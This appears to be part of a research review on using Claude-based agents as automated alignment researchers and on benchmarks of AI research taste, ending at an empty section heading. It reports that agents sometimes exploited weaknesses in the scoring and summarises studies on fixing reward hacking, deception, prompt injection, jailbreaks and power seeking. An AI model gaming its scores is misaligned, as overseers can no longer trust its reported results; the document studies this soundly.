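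OpenAI wants the document's preamble to help resolve ambiguity about how its rules apply. People at the company write the rules and decide whose instructions count, while the model has to interpret the rules in cases they don't clearly cover. Writing a rule once for a great many conversations saves expert time, but the result in each unclear case depends on the model's interpretation.

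## Experiments with AI agents as alignment researchers

After a company decides how its models should behave, it has to find ways to train them to do so. This part of alignment research is slow. Someone proposes a method, runs it, and checks that it fixed the problem without causing another. Models had already taken over some of the labeling, as in Constitutional AI. In two 2026 studies, Anthropic researchers gave much more of the work to agents built on Claude. The agents proposed training methods, wrote the code, ran the experiments and used the results to decide what to try next. Anthropic calls such an agent an *automated alignment researcher*, or AAR. Anthropic sells Claude, but the researchers published their code so that others can check the results.

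### Learning from a weaker teacher

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave the agents a problem called *weak-to-strong supervision*. People may one day have to supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are, and the problem imitates this with two language models. The weaker one, the teacher, labels a set of training examples and gets many of them wrong. The stronger one, the student, learns from those labels. The aim is to make the student do as well as it would have done with correct labels. The score is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

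$$\text{PGR} = \frac{s_{\text{student}} - s_{\text{teacher}}}{s_{\text{ceiling}} - s_{\text{teacher}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{student}}$ is the student's accuracy after learning from the teacher, and $s_{\text{ceiling}}$ is its accuracy after learning from correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student could reach 80% with correct labels. If the student reaches 64.6% after learning from the teacher, its PGR is (64.6 − 60)/(80 − 60) = 0.23. If it reaches 79.4%, its PGR is 0.97.

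In the main task, the models had to tell which of two chatbot answers was better. The student had about eight times as many parameters as the teacher. Two of the study's researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. Each agent had its own workspace, and they shared a forum, a store of code and a server that scored their predictions. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

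The agents had several advantages over the two human researchers. The researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. If the researchers worked eight hours a day, they put in about 110 hours together, a seventh of the agents' total. The agents could also submit predictions as often as they liked, and the best of many scores on the same test is partly luck. But cheap hours and many attempts are much of what automation offers, and luck alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

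Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods. All of them are ways of deciding how far to trust the teacher's labels.

| Method | PGR | Main idea |
|---|---|---|
| Probe and evolution | 0.93 | Compare labels with a pattern in the student's internal activity, then adjust the student until its answers are confident and don't depend on the order of the two options |
| Label correction | 0.78 | Estimate when the teacher tends to be wrong, and correct its labels using the student's own opinion |
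| Overlap density | 0.75 | Keep the half of the examples whose labels best fit the way the student groups similar examples |
| Two-stage curriculum | 0.68 | Train first on the labels the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | Soften the labels of examples that the student barely learns from |

The agents succeeded in many directions that Wen and colleagues had expected to fail. The researchers don't say how many, but if they had screened the proposals using their own judgment, they would have discarded some good ones. They also say they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent proposing them. For this problem, then, agents took over the choice of what to try and most of the work of trying it.

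### Starting directions and fixed workflows

People still made one choice inside the search. Wen and colleagues gave each of the nine agents a different, deliberately vague hint about which direction to take. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), one hint was to use interpretability tools, which examine a network's internal activity, and another was to think about reweighting the training data.

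Nine other agents worked without hints. They soon settled on a few approaches, such as having the student learn from its own predictions, and reached a PGR of a little under 0.7, almost three times the human baseline. The hints therefore added nearly 0.3 and can't have taken long to write, but more than half of the improvement over the human baseline didn't depend on them. There was only one team of each kind, so some of the difference may be luck.

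A model might have been able to write the hints too. In the closest test, Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas before the search began, and the agents did much worse. The ideas were heavily concentrated in a few approaches, and many that sounded principled failed in practice. Because these ideas were detailed, the test doesn't show whether Claude could have written nine vague hints.

Telling the agents how to work also hurt their results. One version made them follow fixed steps: propose ideas, write a plan, write code, run a small test, train in full, analyze the results and repeat. Without these steps, the agents first ran experiments that took little compute to check the assumption behind an idea, and trained in full only if it held. The fixed workflow pushed them into full training too early. This evidence comes from development runs that Wen and colleagues did not repeat at full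 scale, but if it holds up, people improved the results here by making fewer decisions.

### Other tasks and a production model

Wen and colleagues tested whether two of the methods also worked for judging math answers and computer programs. They allowed themselves to retune settings but not to change the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, the latter about double the human baseline. The other reached 0.75 on math but made the student worse on code. It relied on the student's own untrained predictions, which are much weaker for code than for math.

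A trial on a commercial model was less successful. Wen and colleagues used one of the agents' methods to train Claude Sonnet 4 on data about which chat answers are more helpful. The model's score on a held-out test rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. They suspect that asking the model for a single choice between A and B was too simple a way to elicit its preferences, and that its answers were too weak a signal for correcting labels.

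The technical report identifies the method tested in this trial as the label-correction method, which had a PGR of 0.78. Anthropic's summary instead calls it the agents' "most effective" method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* likewise reports that the winning method failed in production. If the technical report is right, the trial didn't show whether the method that reached 0.97 would work on Claude. The result does support Wen and colleagues' warning that agents tend to find tricks suited to particular models and data.

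### Ten failures and a score

The second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), addressed problems that researchers already knew how to measure. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 retrained small open models to correct ten kinds of bad behavior. An earlier version of the paper had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

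For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature, then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to find a fix. In each round, an agent read the survey and the results so far, chose a method and described it in writing. Another model checked the code against the rules, which prohibited copying answers from a stronger model and training on benchmark data. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and a separate program scored it on three to five benchmarks.

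For each benchmark $b$, the program calculated what fraction of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed. It then took the geometric mean over the $n$ benchmarks:

$$c_b = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}, \qquad S = \Big(\prod_{b=1}^{n} c_b\Big)^{1/n}$$

A method scores zero overall if it leaves any benchmark at or below its baseline. The choice of mean can decide which method wins. Suppose method A closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, while method B closes 50% on each. A wins on the ordinary average, 57% to 50%, but B wins on the geometric mean because A scores only (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 40%. Chen and colleagues wanted fixes that worked on every benchmark and built that preference into the score.

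| Failure | What the model did | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploited a proxy instead of doing what the user wanted | 96% |
| Deception | Said things it "knew" to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeyed instructions hidden in the data it was processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complied with harmful requests in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | Let a person's demographic group shape what it wrote | 60% |
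| Privacy violation | Revealed or used personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Took harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Made claims that the source it was given did not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answered confidently when it did not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gave in to the user's mistaken beliefs | 26% |

The agents made progress on all ten, but the benchmarks and target models differ from row to row, so the table doesn't show which failures are easiest to fix in general.

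### What the capability check let through

To catch fixes that ruined the model for other purposes, a program tested the model after every attempt on 300 exam questions from MMLU, 200 grade-school math problems and 200 prompts that measure how well it follows instructions. The program rejected the method if the new model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the old model's.

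This rule can miss large losses. Suppose the old model follows 70% of the 200 instructions. Its interval extends about 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/200) ≈ 6.4 percentage points to either side, and the new model's interval is about as wide, so the two stop overlapping only after a drop of roughly 13 points. Chen and colleagues put the threshold at about 11 to 13 points and say that the check rules out a collapse but doesn't show that capability is unchanged.

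All ten winning methods made the models worse at following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Any one of these drops could be chance. But if the methods had no effect, all ten scores would fall only about once in a thousand tries (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001), or somewhat more often because several of the tests used the same model. The loss is therefore probably real. With four times as many prompts, the threshold would be about half as large, and those five methods would have failed if their drops had stayed the same. The number of test questions therefore affected which methods could win. The revised paper says the methods "largely" preserve capability, a qualifier that was not in the earlier abstract.

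### Why one benchmark was not enough

Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark in all ten cases. The researchers also used Petri, an open-source tool in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behavior and a judge model rates the target's worst response from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The selected methods improved the rating for almost every failure and conversation length, and they also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the ones the agents had trained.

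These results depended on having several benchmarks to optimize. When Chen and colleagues gave one team of agents a single benchmark for prompt injection, the team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second, and it made the model worse on a third (−11.9%). The method also closed 69.4% of the gap on the usual hidden benchmark, so anyone who had checked only that one would have thought it worked generally.

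In a larger experiment on jailbreaks, three teams of eight agents trained and scored a total of 453 methods, with each team optimizing for a different benchmark. Each team improved on its own benchmark, but its winning method changed the average score on three benchmarks the team hadn't seen by no more than 0.03, on a scale from 0 to 1. So the people who chose several benchmarks for each failure did much of the work of making the fixes general.

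Higher scores also didn't always mean safer behavior. For prompt injection, Petri's ratings were 8.7 for the untrained model, 2.5 for a method from the middle of the ranking and 2.1 for the winner. For deception, the middle method did about as well as the winner (5.4 and 5.7, down from 7.5 before training). The second half of the search may have produced little improvement that the audit could detect. But Chen and colleagues audited only four methods for each failure, and they list several other explanations, including a limit on how safe such small models can become.

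### Thirty human ideas

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers $150 an hour to propose training methods. The researchers had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. Chen and colleagues then implemented and scored the ideas.

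The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On jailbreaks, for example, the agents closed 67% of the gap, while the best human idea closed 10%. An agent cost roughly $4 an hour, not counting the processors that trained the models.

But the researchers could not test an idea, see its score and revise it, whereas each winning agent method was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The scoring was also harsh on first attempts, because an idea scored zero if even one benchmark didn't improve or one capability check failed. All nine human ideas for reward hacking and social bias scored zero. Chen and colleagues accept that this was not a direct comparison, and note that researchers at leading AI companies, with more time and resources, might have had stronger ideas.

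Averages can make the difference between the agents and people look larger than it was. In its summary of the study, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while people closed 20%. The first figure averages the agents' final results over several runs, but the second averages six untested ideas, good and bad. Anthropic also reports that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. If the agents' figure in that comparison was 82%, the best human idea closed about 68% of the gap.

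Those two methods were also much alike. Both trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure that it gives to a neutral question. The agents' version added refinements, such as pairs of examples that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement. The researcher seems to have found the right approach without running an experiment, but the agents could improve theirs by testing it. The results are better evidence for the value of repeated testing than for a difference in the quality of ideas.

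### Whether the agents needed human direction

Chen and colleagues also used the human ideas as starting points. In 30 runs, the agents had to implement one human idea faithfully and could then improve it or abandon it for something better. In 30 other runs, they chose their own starting point. The two groups did about equally well.

For jailbreaks, the researchers also gave each of a team's five agents a different human idea. They compared these teams with teams that shared one human idea and teams that had none, running each kind seven times. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, but the difference was within the margin of error.

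The different ideas did widen the search at first. Chen and colleagues measured the variety of recent proposals by their entropy across eight families of methods. Entropy is 0 bits when every proposal belongs to the same family and 3 bits when all eight families are equally common. Teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits and teams with one shared idea at 1.5, but the difference disappeared within about 20 proposals. In the second half of the run, all the teams were near 0.4 bits, equivalent to 92% of proposals belonging to one family and the rest to another.

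So human direction helped in Wen and colleagues' study but not in this one. The experiments differed in several ways that could explain this.

| | Wen and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Problem | Open, with weak existing methods | Well studied, with good existing methods |
| Human direction | A vague hint, different for each agent | A complete method to implement first |
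| Comparison | One team with hints, one without | 30 runs with an idea, 30 without |
| Effect | Higher PGR, reached sooner | No clear difference |

Human direction helped agents in the April 2026 study but not in the August one. The newer model may have been better at choosing its own direction, but the type of guidance explains the difference equally well. In Wen and colleagues' development runs, detailed ideas also failed to help, although Claude had written those, and only vague hints did. Chen and colleagues didn't test vague hints.

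Differences between the problems may matter too. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on earlier research. When the literature already points to a good approach, agents lose little by all using it. Most of the existing methods for weak-to-strong supervision reached only about 0.2, so agents working on that problem had more to gain by trying different approaches. Giving the same model both kinds of guidance on both problems could separate these explanations.

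Even the agents without a human starting point relied on human research. Both groups had the same survey of the literature, so, as Chen and colleagues point out, the experiment tested whether a person needs to choose the direction but not whether human ideas help. In runs on sycophancy without internet access, agents closed 29.4% of the gap with the survey and 20.7% without it. This is weak evidence because there was only one run of each kind, but if the difference is real, the agents still depended on judgments in earlier papers.

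A program may also be able to widen the search. In another experiment, a model rejected every proposal it rated as not surprising enough. The best score on sycophancy rose from 23% to 34%, but the winning method did worse in the Petri audit. On power seeking, the best score stayed at 41%, but the audit result was much better. Without the audit, the filter would have appeared to help on sycophancy and make no difference on power seeking.

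### Training a stronger Claude model

All these experiments used small models. In a final trial, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is slightly more capable by a standard index (158 versus 156). The early version had received some initial alignment training, but not most of what Anthropic gives a model before release. Sonnet 5 could create training data but could not change the training method.

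It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 examples, made from simple templates and public datasets, and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score across the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8 closes 72% of that gap.

The result is impressive, but the comparison favors the agent. It optimized for the same kind of audit that measured its success, whereas Anthropic's alignment training has to cover more than these ten failures. Anthropic's summary calls the solution roughly 15,000 times more efficient than the company's own procedure, but that figure compares the data needed for jobs of different sizes. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

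The trial nevertheless went much better than the earlier one with Sonnet 4. This time the agent worked directly on the large model and saw its scores, whereas the earlier trial had transferred a finished method from a small model to a large one. Agents may therefore do better when they can search for methods on the model people want to improve, although each attempt then takes more compute.

### The decisions people kept

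In both studies, people decided what the agents should work on and how to score their work. Wen and colleagues chose the problem, the two models and the measure. They also put substantial effort into the datasets, for example by making correct and incorrect programs equally common at every level of difficulty. Chen and colleagues chose the ten failures, the models to repair and the rules that every method had to follow.

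They also inspected the benchmarks by hand. Before admitting one, they read about 25 of its examples and 25 responses from a model, and checked four things:

- The answer key was correct for those examples.
- The benchmark differed from the others for the same failure, so that they weren't measuring the same thing twice.
- It provoked the intended behavior, and the model hadn't just misunderstood the task.
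- It could run in about 30 minutes, if necessary in a shortened form.

Chen and colleagues also had to judge what counts as the same failure when they chose the hidden benchmarks. A model that lies under pressure may need a different fix from one that lies because somebody told it to, so they chose benchmarks that tested the same underlying problem in new situations. If they had defined deception more broadly, the same method might have failed the hidden test.

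This work probably took little new expert time. Three to five benchmarks for each failure, plus a hidden one, make 40 to 60 in total. At 50 examples and responses each, somebody had to read 2,000 to 3,000 items. If each took a minute, that is 33 to 50 hours, or about a week's work for one person, plus the time spent on benchmarks that failed the inspection. Other researchers had already spent far longer building most of the benchmarks. Still, the experiments with single benchmarks show how much the results depended on this human work.

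Some of the rules reflected preferences that no experiment could settle. In a week-long run, twelve agents tried to reduce ten kinds of harmful behavior at once in an open model with 32 billion parameters. The highest-scoring version got 48.0 out of 100, but it was rejected because it refused harmless requests more often than the untrained model did, which one rule prohibited. On a scale from 1 to 10 for unjustified refusals, it averaged 1.87 and the untrained model 1.01. The best version that passed every check scored 21.6. Another company might accept the extra refusals in exchange for a much safer model. Chen and colleagues had decided in advance not to, and the rule against them accounted for 69 of the 73 rejections in that run.

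Agents in both studies sometimes exploited weaknesses in the scoring, so people also had to decide which results were valid and set up checks to find the invalid ones. In the second study, models did most of the checking, using rules people had written.

In the earlier version of their paper, Chen and colleagues described this division of labor by writing that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. In the revision, they credit pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations instead. This is more accurate, because fallible people had chosen and checked the benchmarks. They did this before the search, when they could take their time, and they didn't have to judge each of the 1,601 methods the agents proposed.

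Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving "from proposing and executing ideas to designing evals" (tests). In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) similarly expects agents to automate much of the work of designing and running experiments, but counts benchmark design as conceptual work, which is harder to automate because there is no reliable signal of progress. Cotton-Barratt adds that designing benchmarks is often the hardest part of empirical alignment research today, which would mean that the two studies automated the easier part.

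The studies also covered only problems with a usable score, and Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much of alignment research has none. Some failures that a test could in principle measure are too new or too rare for anyone to have built one. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict such failures from earlier generations of AI systems, and building a program that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. That program would do much of the work of building a benchmark, but a person or another program would first have to recognize the examples as failures.

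## Tests of research judgment in AI systems

It takes what researchers call *research taste* to notice that a few odd examples belong to a new kind of failure and to decide whether that failure deserves attention. If AI systems are acquiring this taste, they may also take over the judgments that people still made in the alignment studies.

### Three parts of research taste

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides research taste into picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results. An earlier test, *TastyBench* (Mahajan and colleagues, 2025), separates strategic taste, choosing which direction to pursue, from tactical taste, choosing how to pursue it. It defines taste as the judgment that guides a researcher through open-ended decisions with no obvious way to find the right answer. This report has used human judgment in a similar sense, to mean a choice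 that no given rule or score settles.

This makes taste awkward to test. A test needs a standard for good answers, and a decision with an agreed standard is less a matter of taste. *TastyBench*'s standard was how quickly papers gathered citations, which rewards fashionable topics as well as good ones. Later tests with other standards include TasteVal, *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), and SnyderBench, which two political scientists describe in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026).

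| Test | Part of taste | What counts as good |
|---|---|---|
| TasteVal | Designing experiments and interpreting results | A score on held-back data |
| TASTE | Judging proposed problems and plans | The preferences of AI safety researchers |
| IdeaTaste | Choosing problems and methods | Similarity to papers that people published later |
| SnyderBench | Choosing questions and designing studies | Blind comparison with a leading scholar's papers |

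### Designing experiments for a known score

TasteVal has eight machine learning tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn keep secret so that solutions can't leak into training data. They published one task that they hadn't used. It provides about 5 billion tokens (word fragments) of raw web text in nine languages, and the researcher must choose 500 million of them to train a small language model. The score is the model's prediction error, averaged equally across the languages. The pool has 1.21 billion tokens of German but only 12 million of Zulu, so giving each language an equal share would mean repeating all the Zulu text four or five times. A researcher with good taste has a sense of whether repeating text, filtering out junk or accepting less Zulu will work best, and which to test first.

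The model being tested describes each experiment, and a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it and reports the results. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor. The model sees its score on validation data but is judged on a hidden test score. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked with the same coding agent and limits. The experts could not use AI to design or interpret experiments, but they were paid to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

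Jaffe and Sherburn measure taste as a *compute multiplier*. If the best expert takes 40 hours of computing time to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 40/20 = 2. If the model does worse than the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score. For example, if the model needed all 40 hours to reach that score and the expert passed it after 10, the multiplier is 10/40 = 0.25. The overall figure is a geometric mean over six runs per task and then over tasks.

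Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) across seven tasks; it refused the eighth. The interval is wide because a model's multiplier can vary greatly between tasks. The comparison is demanding because it sets the model's average run against the best expert's attempt. A run with Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, including the processor, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123.

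### Saving time and getting better results

The compute multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. Jaffe and Sherburn also compared final scores, ignoring how long each run took. On a scale where a naive solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1, the models' final scores doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no significant break in the trend.

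The way experiments usually progress could explain much of the difference. Suppose an expert improves quickly at first and then slowly:

| Model's final score | When the expert reached that score | Model's compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.6 hours | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 2 hours | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 10 hours | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 40 hours | 1 |

Going from 0.4 to 0.5 improves the final score by 25%, and so does going from 0.8 to 1.0, but the first raises the multiplier by 25% while the second quadruples it. Steady progress in final scores can therefore make the multiplier appear to accelerate suddenly as models approach expert level. This may be only part of the explanation, because the real calculation is more complicated. Jaffe and Sherburn compare each model with whichever of three references is closest to it in age, then convert the result. Either way, a multiplier that doubles every three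 months doesn't mean that the results get twice as good.

The multiplier also combines two parts of taste that may be developing at different speeds. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. So models can beat experts overall while being worse at deciding whether a result is more than chance.

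### Whether efficient search is taste

The compute multiplier may not measure taste. If a tool like Auto-WEKA finds good settings in fewer trials than a person does, it has more taste than that person by TasteVal's definition. Either machines have had a narrow kind of taste since 2013, or the definition also covers ordinary optimization.

Jaffe and Sherburn's own analysis supports the second reading. They had a model sort 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. *Tuned* submissions followed an existing recipe, *composed* ones combined known parts, and *modified* ones changed the structure of a part. No submission was *invented*, which required a part that didn't exist in the literature. Neither were any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. Jaffe and Sherburn conclude that progress on the benchmark has come mainly from "shallow and moderate optimization".

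But the human experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified. Forty hours on one processor may leave little room for invention, or these problems may not need it, so the test can't show that people have a deeper kind of taste that models lack. Much of the experts' skill on these tasks was apparently also good optimization, which machines are acquiring.

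TasteVal leaves out the choice of problem, as Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge, and also the choice of score. In the web text task, a company with mostly German customers would not want every language to count equally.

### Judging proposals as researchers do

TASTE tests whether models can tell which research is worth doing. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research in response to 45 questions. One question asked what to study when defenses score well on benchmarks but new attacks still get through in deployment. Ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four researchers worked on each question, first scoring the proposals alone, then discussing their disagreements in pairs and revising their scores.

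At first, when one researcher preferred a proposal, researchers from the other pair shared the preference 53% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. The table shows how agreement depended on discussion and on the first researcher's stated confidence.

| Confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
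| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Overall agreement fell slightly after discussion. Agreement was clearly better than chance only for confident judgments made after discussion, which accounted for 65 of 353 comparisons. Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from such judgments and required a gap of at least two points between the proposals' scores. This left 92 pairs, and they estimate that another researcher would agree with the label 77% of the time. These pairs are the easier cases, and most of the original comparisons had no reliable human answer to test a model against.

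In the recorded discussions, 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, and 9% because someone didn't know about relevant earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations, for example about whether a technique would generalize, and 21% from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. Experiments could eventually show whether a technique generalizes, but not how much novelty should count.

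The 19 models scored between about 41% and 60%, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest. With only 92 pairs, its score is weak evidence of skill, since we would also expect the best of 19 models guessing independently to get about 60%. Better evidence that Fable 5 wasn't guessing is that its accuracy rose from 48% to 60% when it was allowed to reason for longer, and that it reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

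Together, these figures imply that Fable 5 got only about 4 of the other 18 pairs right, far worse than guessing. Both proposals in those pairs answered the same question, and models tended to favor the one that answered it more directly, although they had been told not to focus on that. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points. Part of the gap between models and people therefore comes from a specific bias, which should be easier to fix than a general lack of judgment.

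A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers could discuss and revise their judgments but the models couldn't. The response was that this was true, but that varying the models' reasoning effort was a more principled way to give them extra thought. The objection has some merit, since people working alone also did little better than chance. A useful experiment would test whether two models agree with people more often after discussing a pair.

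Models might also learn such preferences from a record of past decisions. In *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) trained language models on journals' publication decisions and had them sort short management research pitches into four levels of quality. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Leading models without this training averaged 31%, panels of editors reached 42%, and the best trained model reached 59%. That model may have learned what makes research good, or just what journals tend to accept, but either way the standard came from earlier human judgments.

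### Comparing proposals with later papers

A model that copied people's preferences perfectly would also copy their mistakes, and one with better judgment than the researchers would lose points whenever it disagreed with them. IdeaTaste has the same weakness, but Zhong and colleagues tried to measure how much it mattered.

Zhong and colleagues gave AI agents the literature of four research fields up to the end of 2025 and had them write proposals. They then compared more than 90,000 proposals with papers that people in those fields published between January and August 2026. Another language model judged whether a proposal and a paper shared features such as a problem, a motivation or an approach. Because researchers don't all have the same ideas, the team used the overlap among the 2026 papers as the human level. The agents reached about 26% of that level in the literature they cited and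 18% in their ideas. Writing as many proposals as there were papers helped only a little.

The agents found the right problems more often than the right approaches, but people also differ more in their approaches than in their choice of problems. In machine learning systems, one of the four fields, 28% of the 2026 papers shared a problem with another paper, and 4% shared an approach. The most successful group of agents matched 12% of the papers on the problem and 1.3% on the approach, so it was proportionally somewhat further behind people on approaches.

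Eleven reviewers rated 192 documents to test whether the unusual proposals were good. Half were proposals and half were papers from 2026, and the reviewers were not told which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, papers averaged 49 overall and proposals 39. The gap was largest for expected success, where papers averaged 71 and proposals 50. Proposals that matched no human paper scored 47 for expected success, while those that matched one scored 54. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker ideas rather than overlooked opportunities.

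That conclusion is only partly convincing. The unmatched proposals were almost as good overall as the matched ones (38 and 39). Reviewers also correctly identified 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, which may have lowered their ratings. And ideas that fail in experiments are less likely to be published, so the papers had already been filtered in a way the proposals hadn't.

How often a model matched human ideas was also a poor guide to the quality of its own. Llama 4 Scout, released in April 2025, matched the most human ideas and got the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few and got the highest, 46.9, close to the average for the papers. Reviewers rated its proposals above the papers for soundness and contribution, but below them for feasibility and expected success.

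Variety is a separate problem, because a hundred good proposals are less useful if they are all alike. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) gave models the literature that came before real papers and compared the models' ideas with those in the papers. The models' ideas covered a substantially narrower range of problems and contributions. The teams of alignment agents that worked on jailbreaks narrowed their proposals in a similar way.

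### Better designs for less important questions

Hall and Myers tested how well AI models choose research questions and, separately, how well they design studies, in a field that has no automatic score for either. They asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics, and gave them summaries of 22 papers by James Snyder, a leading political economist, as examples of good taste. Graders, who were either PhD candidates in American politics or AI models, compared each proposal with a condensed version of one of Snyder's highly cited papers without knowing which was which. They judged which design would answer its question more convincingly and which study would teach more about something important.

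Graders preferred GPT-4's designs to Snyder's only 9% of the time. The designs of almost all the leading models released since January 2026 beat Snyder's. Older models often compared states that had adopted a policy with states that hadn't, although those states may differ in many other ways. The newer models looked for natural experiments, in which something close to chance decides who is affected. But graders still mostly found Snyder's questions more valuable.

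The choice of papers may have exaggerated this contrast. Some of the papers are decades old, and methods for separating cause from coincidence have since improved, so their designs are easier to beat. The papers are also highly cited, probably in part because they asked important questions, so their questions set a high standard. New proposals by working political scientists would make a fairer comparison.

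The human graders also did not consistently agree on which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that the value of a research question may partly depend on a person having asked it. If so, a model can't improve its score by finding objectively better questions. However, the models would have won about half the comparisons if all the graders had disagreed at random, and they won fewer. Some human graders must therefore have shared at least a weak preference for Snyder's questions, unless the AI graders account for the result.

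### Whether a score explains the pattern

These results suggest that models are strong where a score exists and weaker where human preference is the standard. TasteVal directly tests the first claim. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the validation data, and told the models only that a score existed. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts could see the score, so the comparison understates how well the models did without it.

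The models responded by making their own tests. Opus 5.0 often built one from public data to approximate the hidden test. Opus 4.5 usually set aside some of its training data, but results on that data often predicted the hidden score poorly. Deciding what to measure has so far been one of the main jobs left to people, and the newer model did part of it here. But it was approximating a score that somebody had already chosen, which is easier than deciding what the score should reward.

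SnyderBench doesn't fit the second half of the pattern. Its models had no score to optimize for either part of the task, and graders' preferences decided both, yet the newest models won on design. Shared standards in a field may matter more than having a score to optimize. Political scientists have written a great deal about what makes a causal design credible, and models can learn from that work. There is much less agreement in the field about which questions matter, so models have less to learn from when choosing them.

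Shared standards don't explain everything, because the models did badly on TASTE even though its pairs were chosen because people agreed on them. IdeaTaste's results also count against that explanation, since its agents were better at finding the field's problems than at working out how to solve them. These results could reflect the models tested. IdeaTaste used several small or inexpensive ones, while SnyderBench included some of the strongest available. TASTE's results date from August 2026 and don't include Opus 5.5, which did best on TasteVal two months later. Running the same recent models on all four tests would show how much of the disagreement comes from the tests themselves.

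A better test of problem choice would have people and models pick from the same proposals, then compare their picks with the results of carrying out every proposal. This would expose proposals that looked good but failed, and it would give a model credit for being right when the experts were wrong. It would also be expensive, and people would still have to decide how to weigh a small, immediately useful fix against discovering an unknown danger.

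## Arguments and forecasts about which judgments stay with people

The tests of research taste compare people with the models of 2026, and models have been improving quickly. Some researchers expect human judgment to last longest where nobody can measure success, while others expect AI to take over those judgments too. Separately, several AI companies say people should keep certain decisions even if machines become better at making them.

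### Judgment where nobody can measure success

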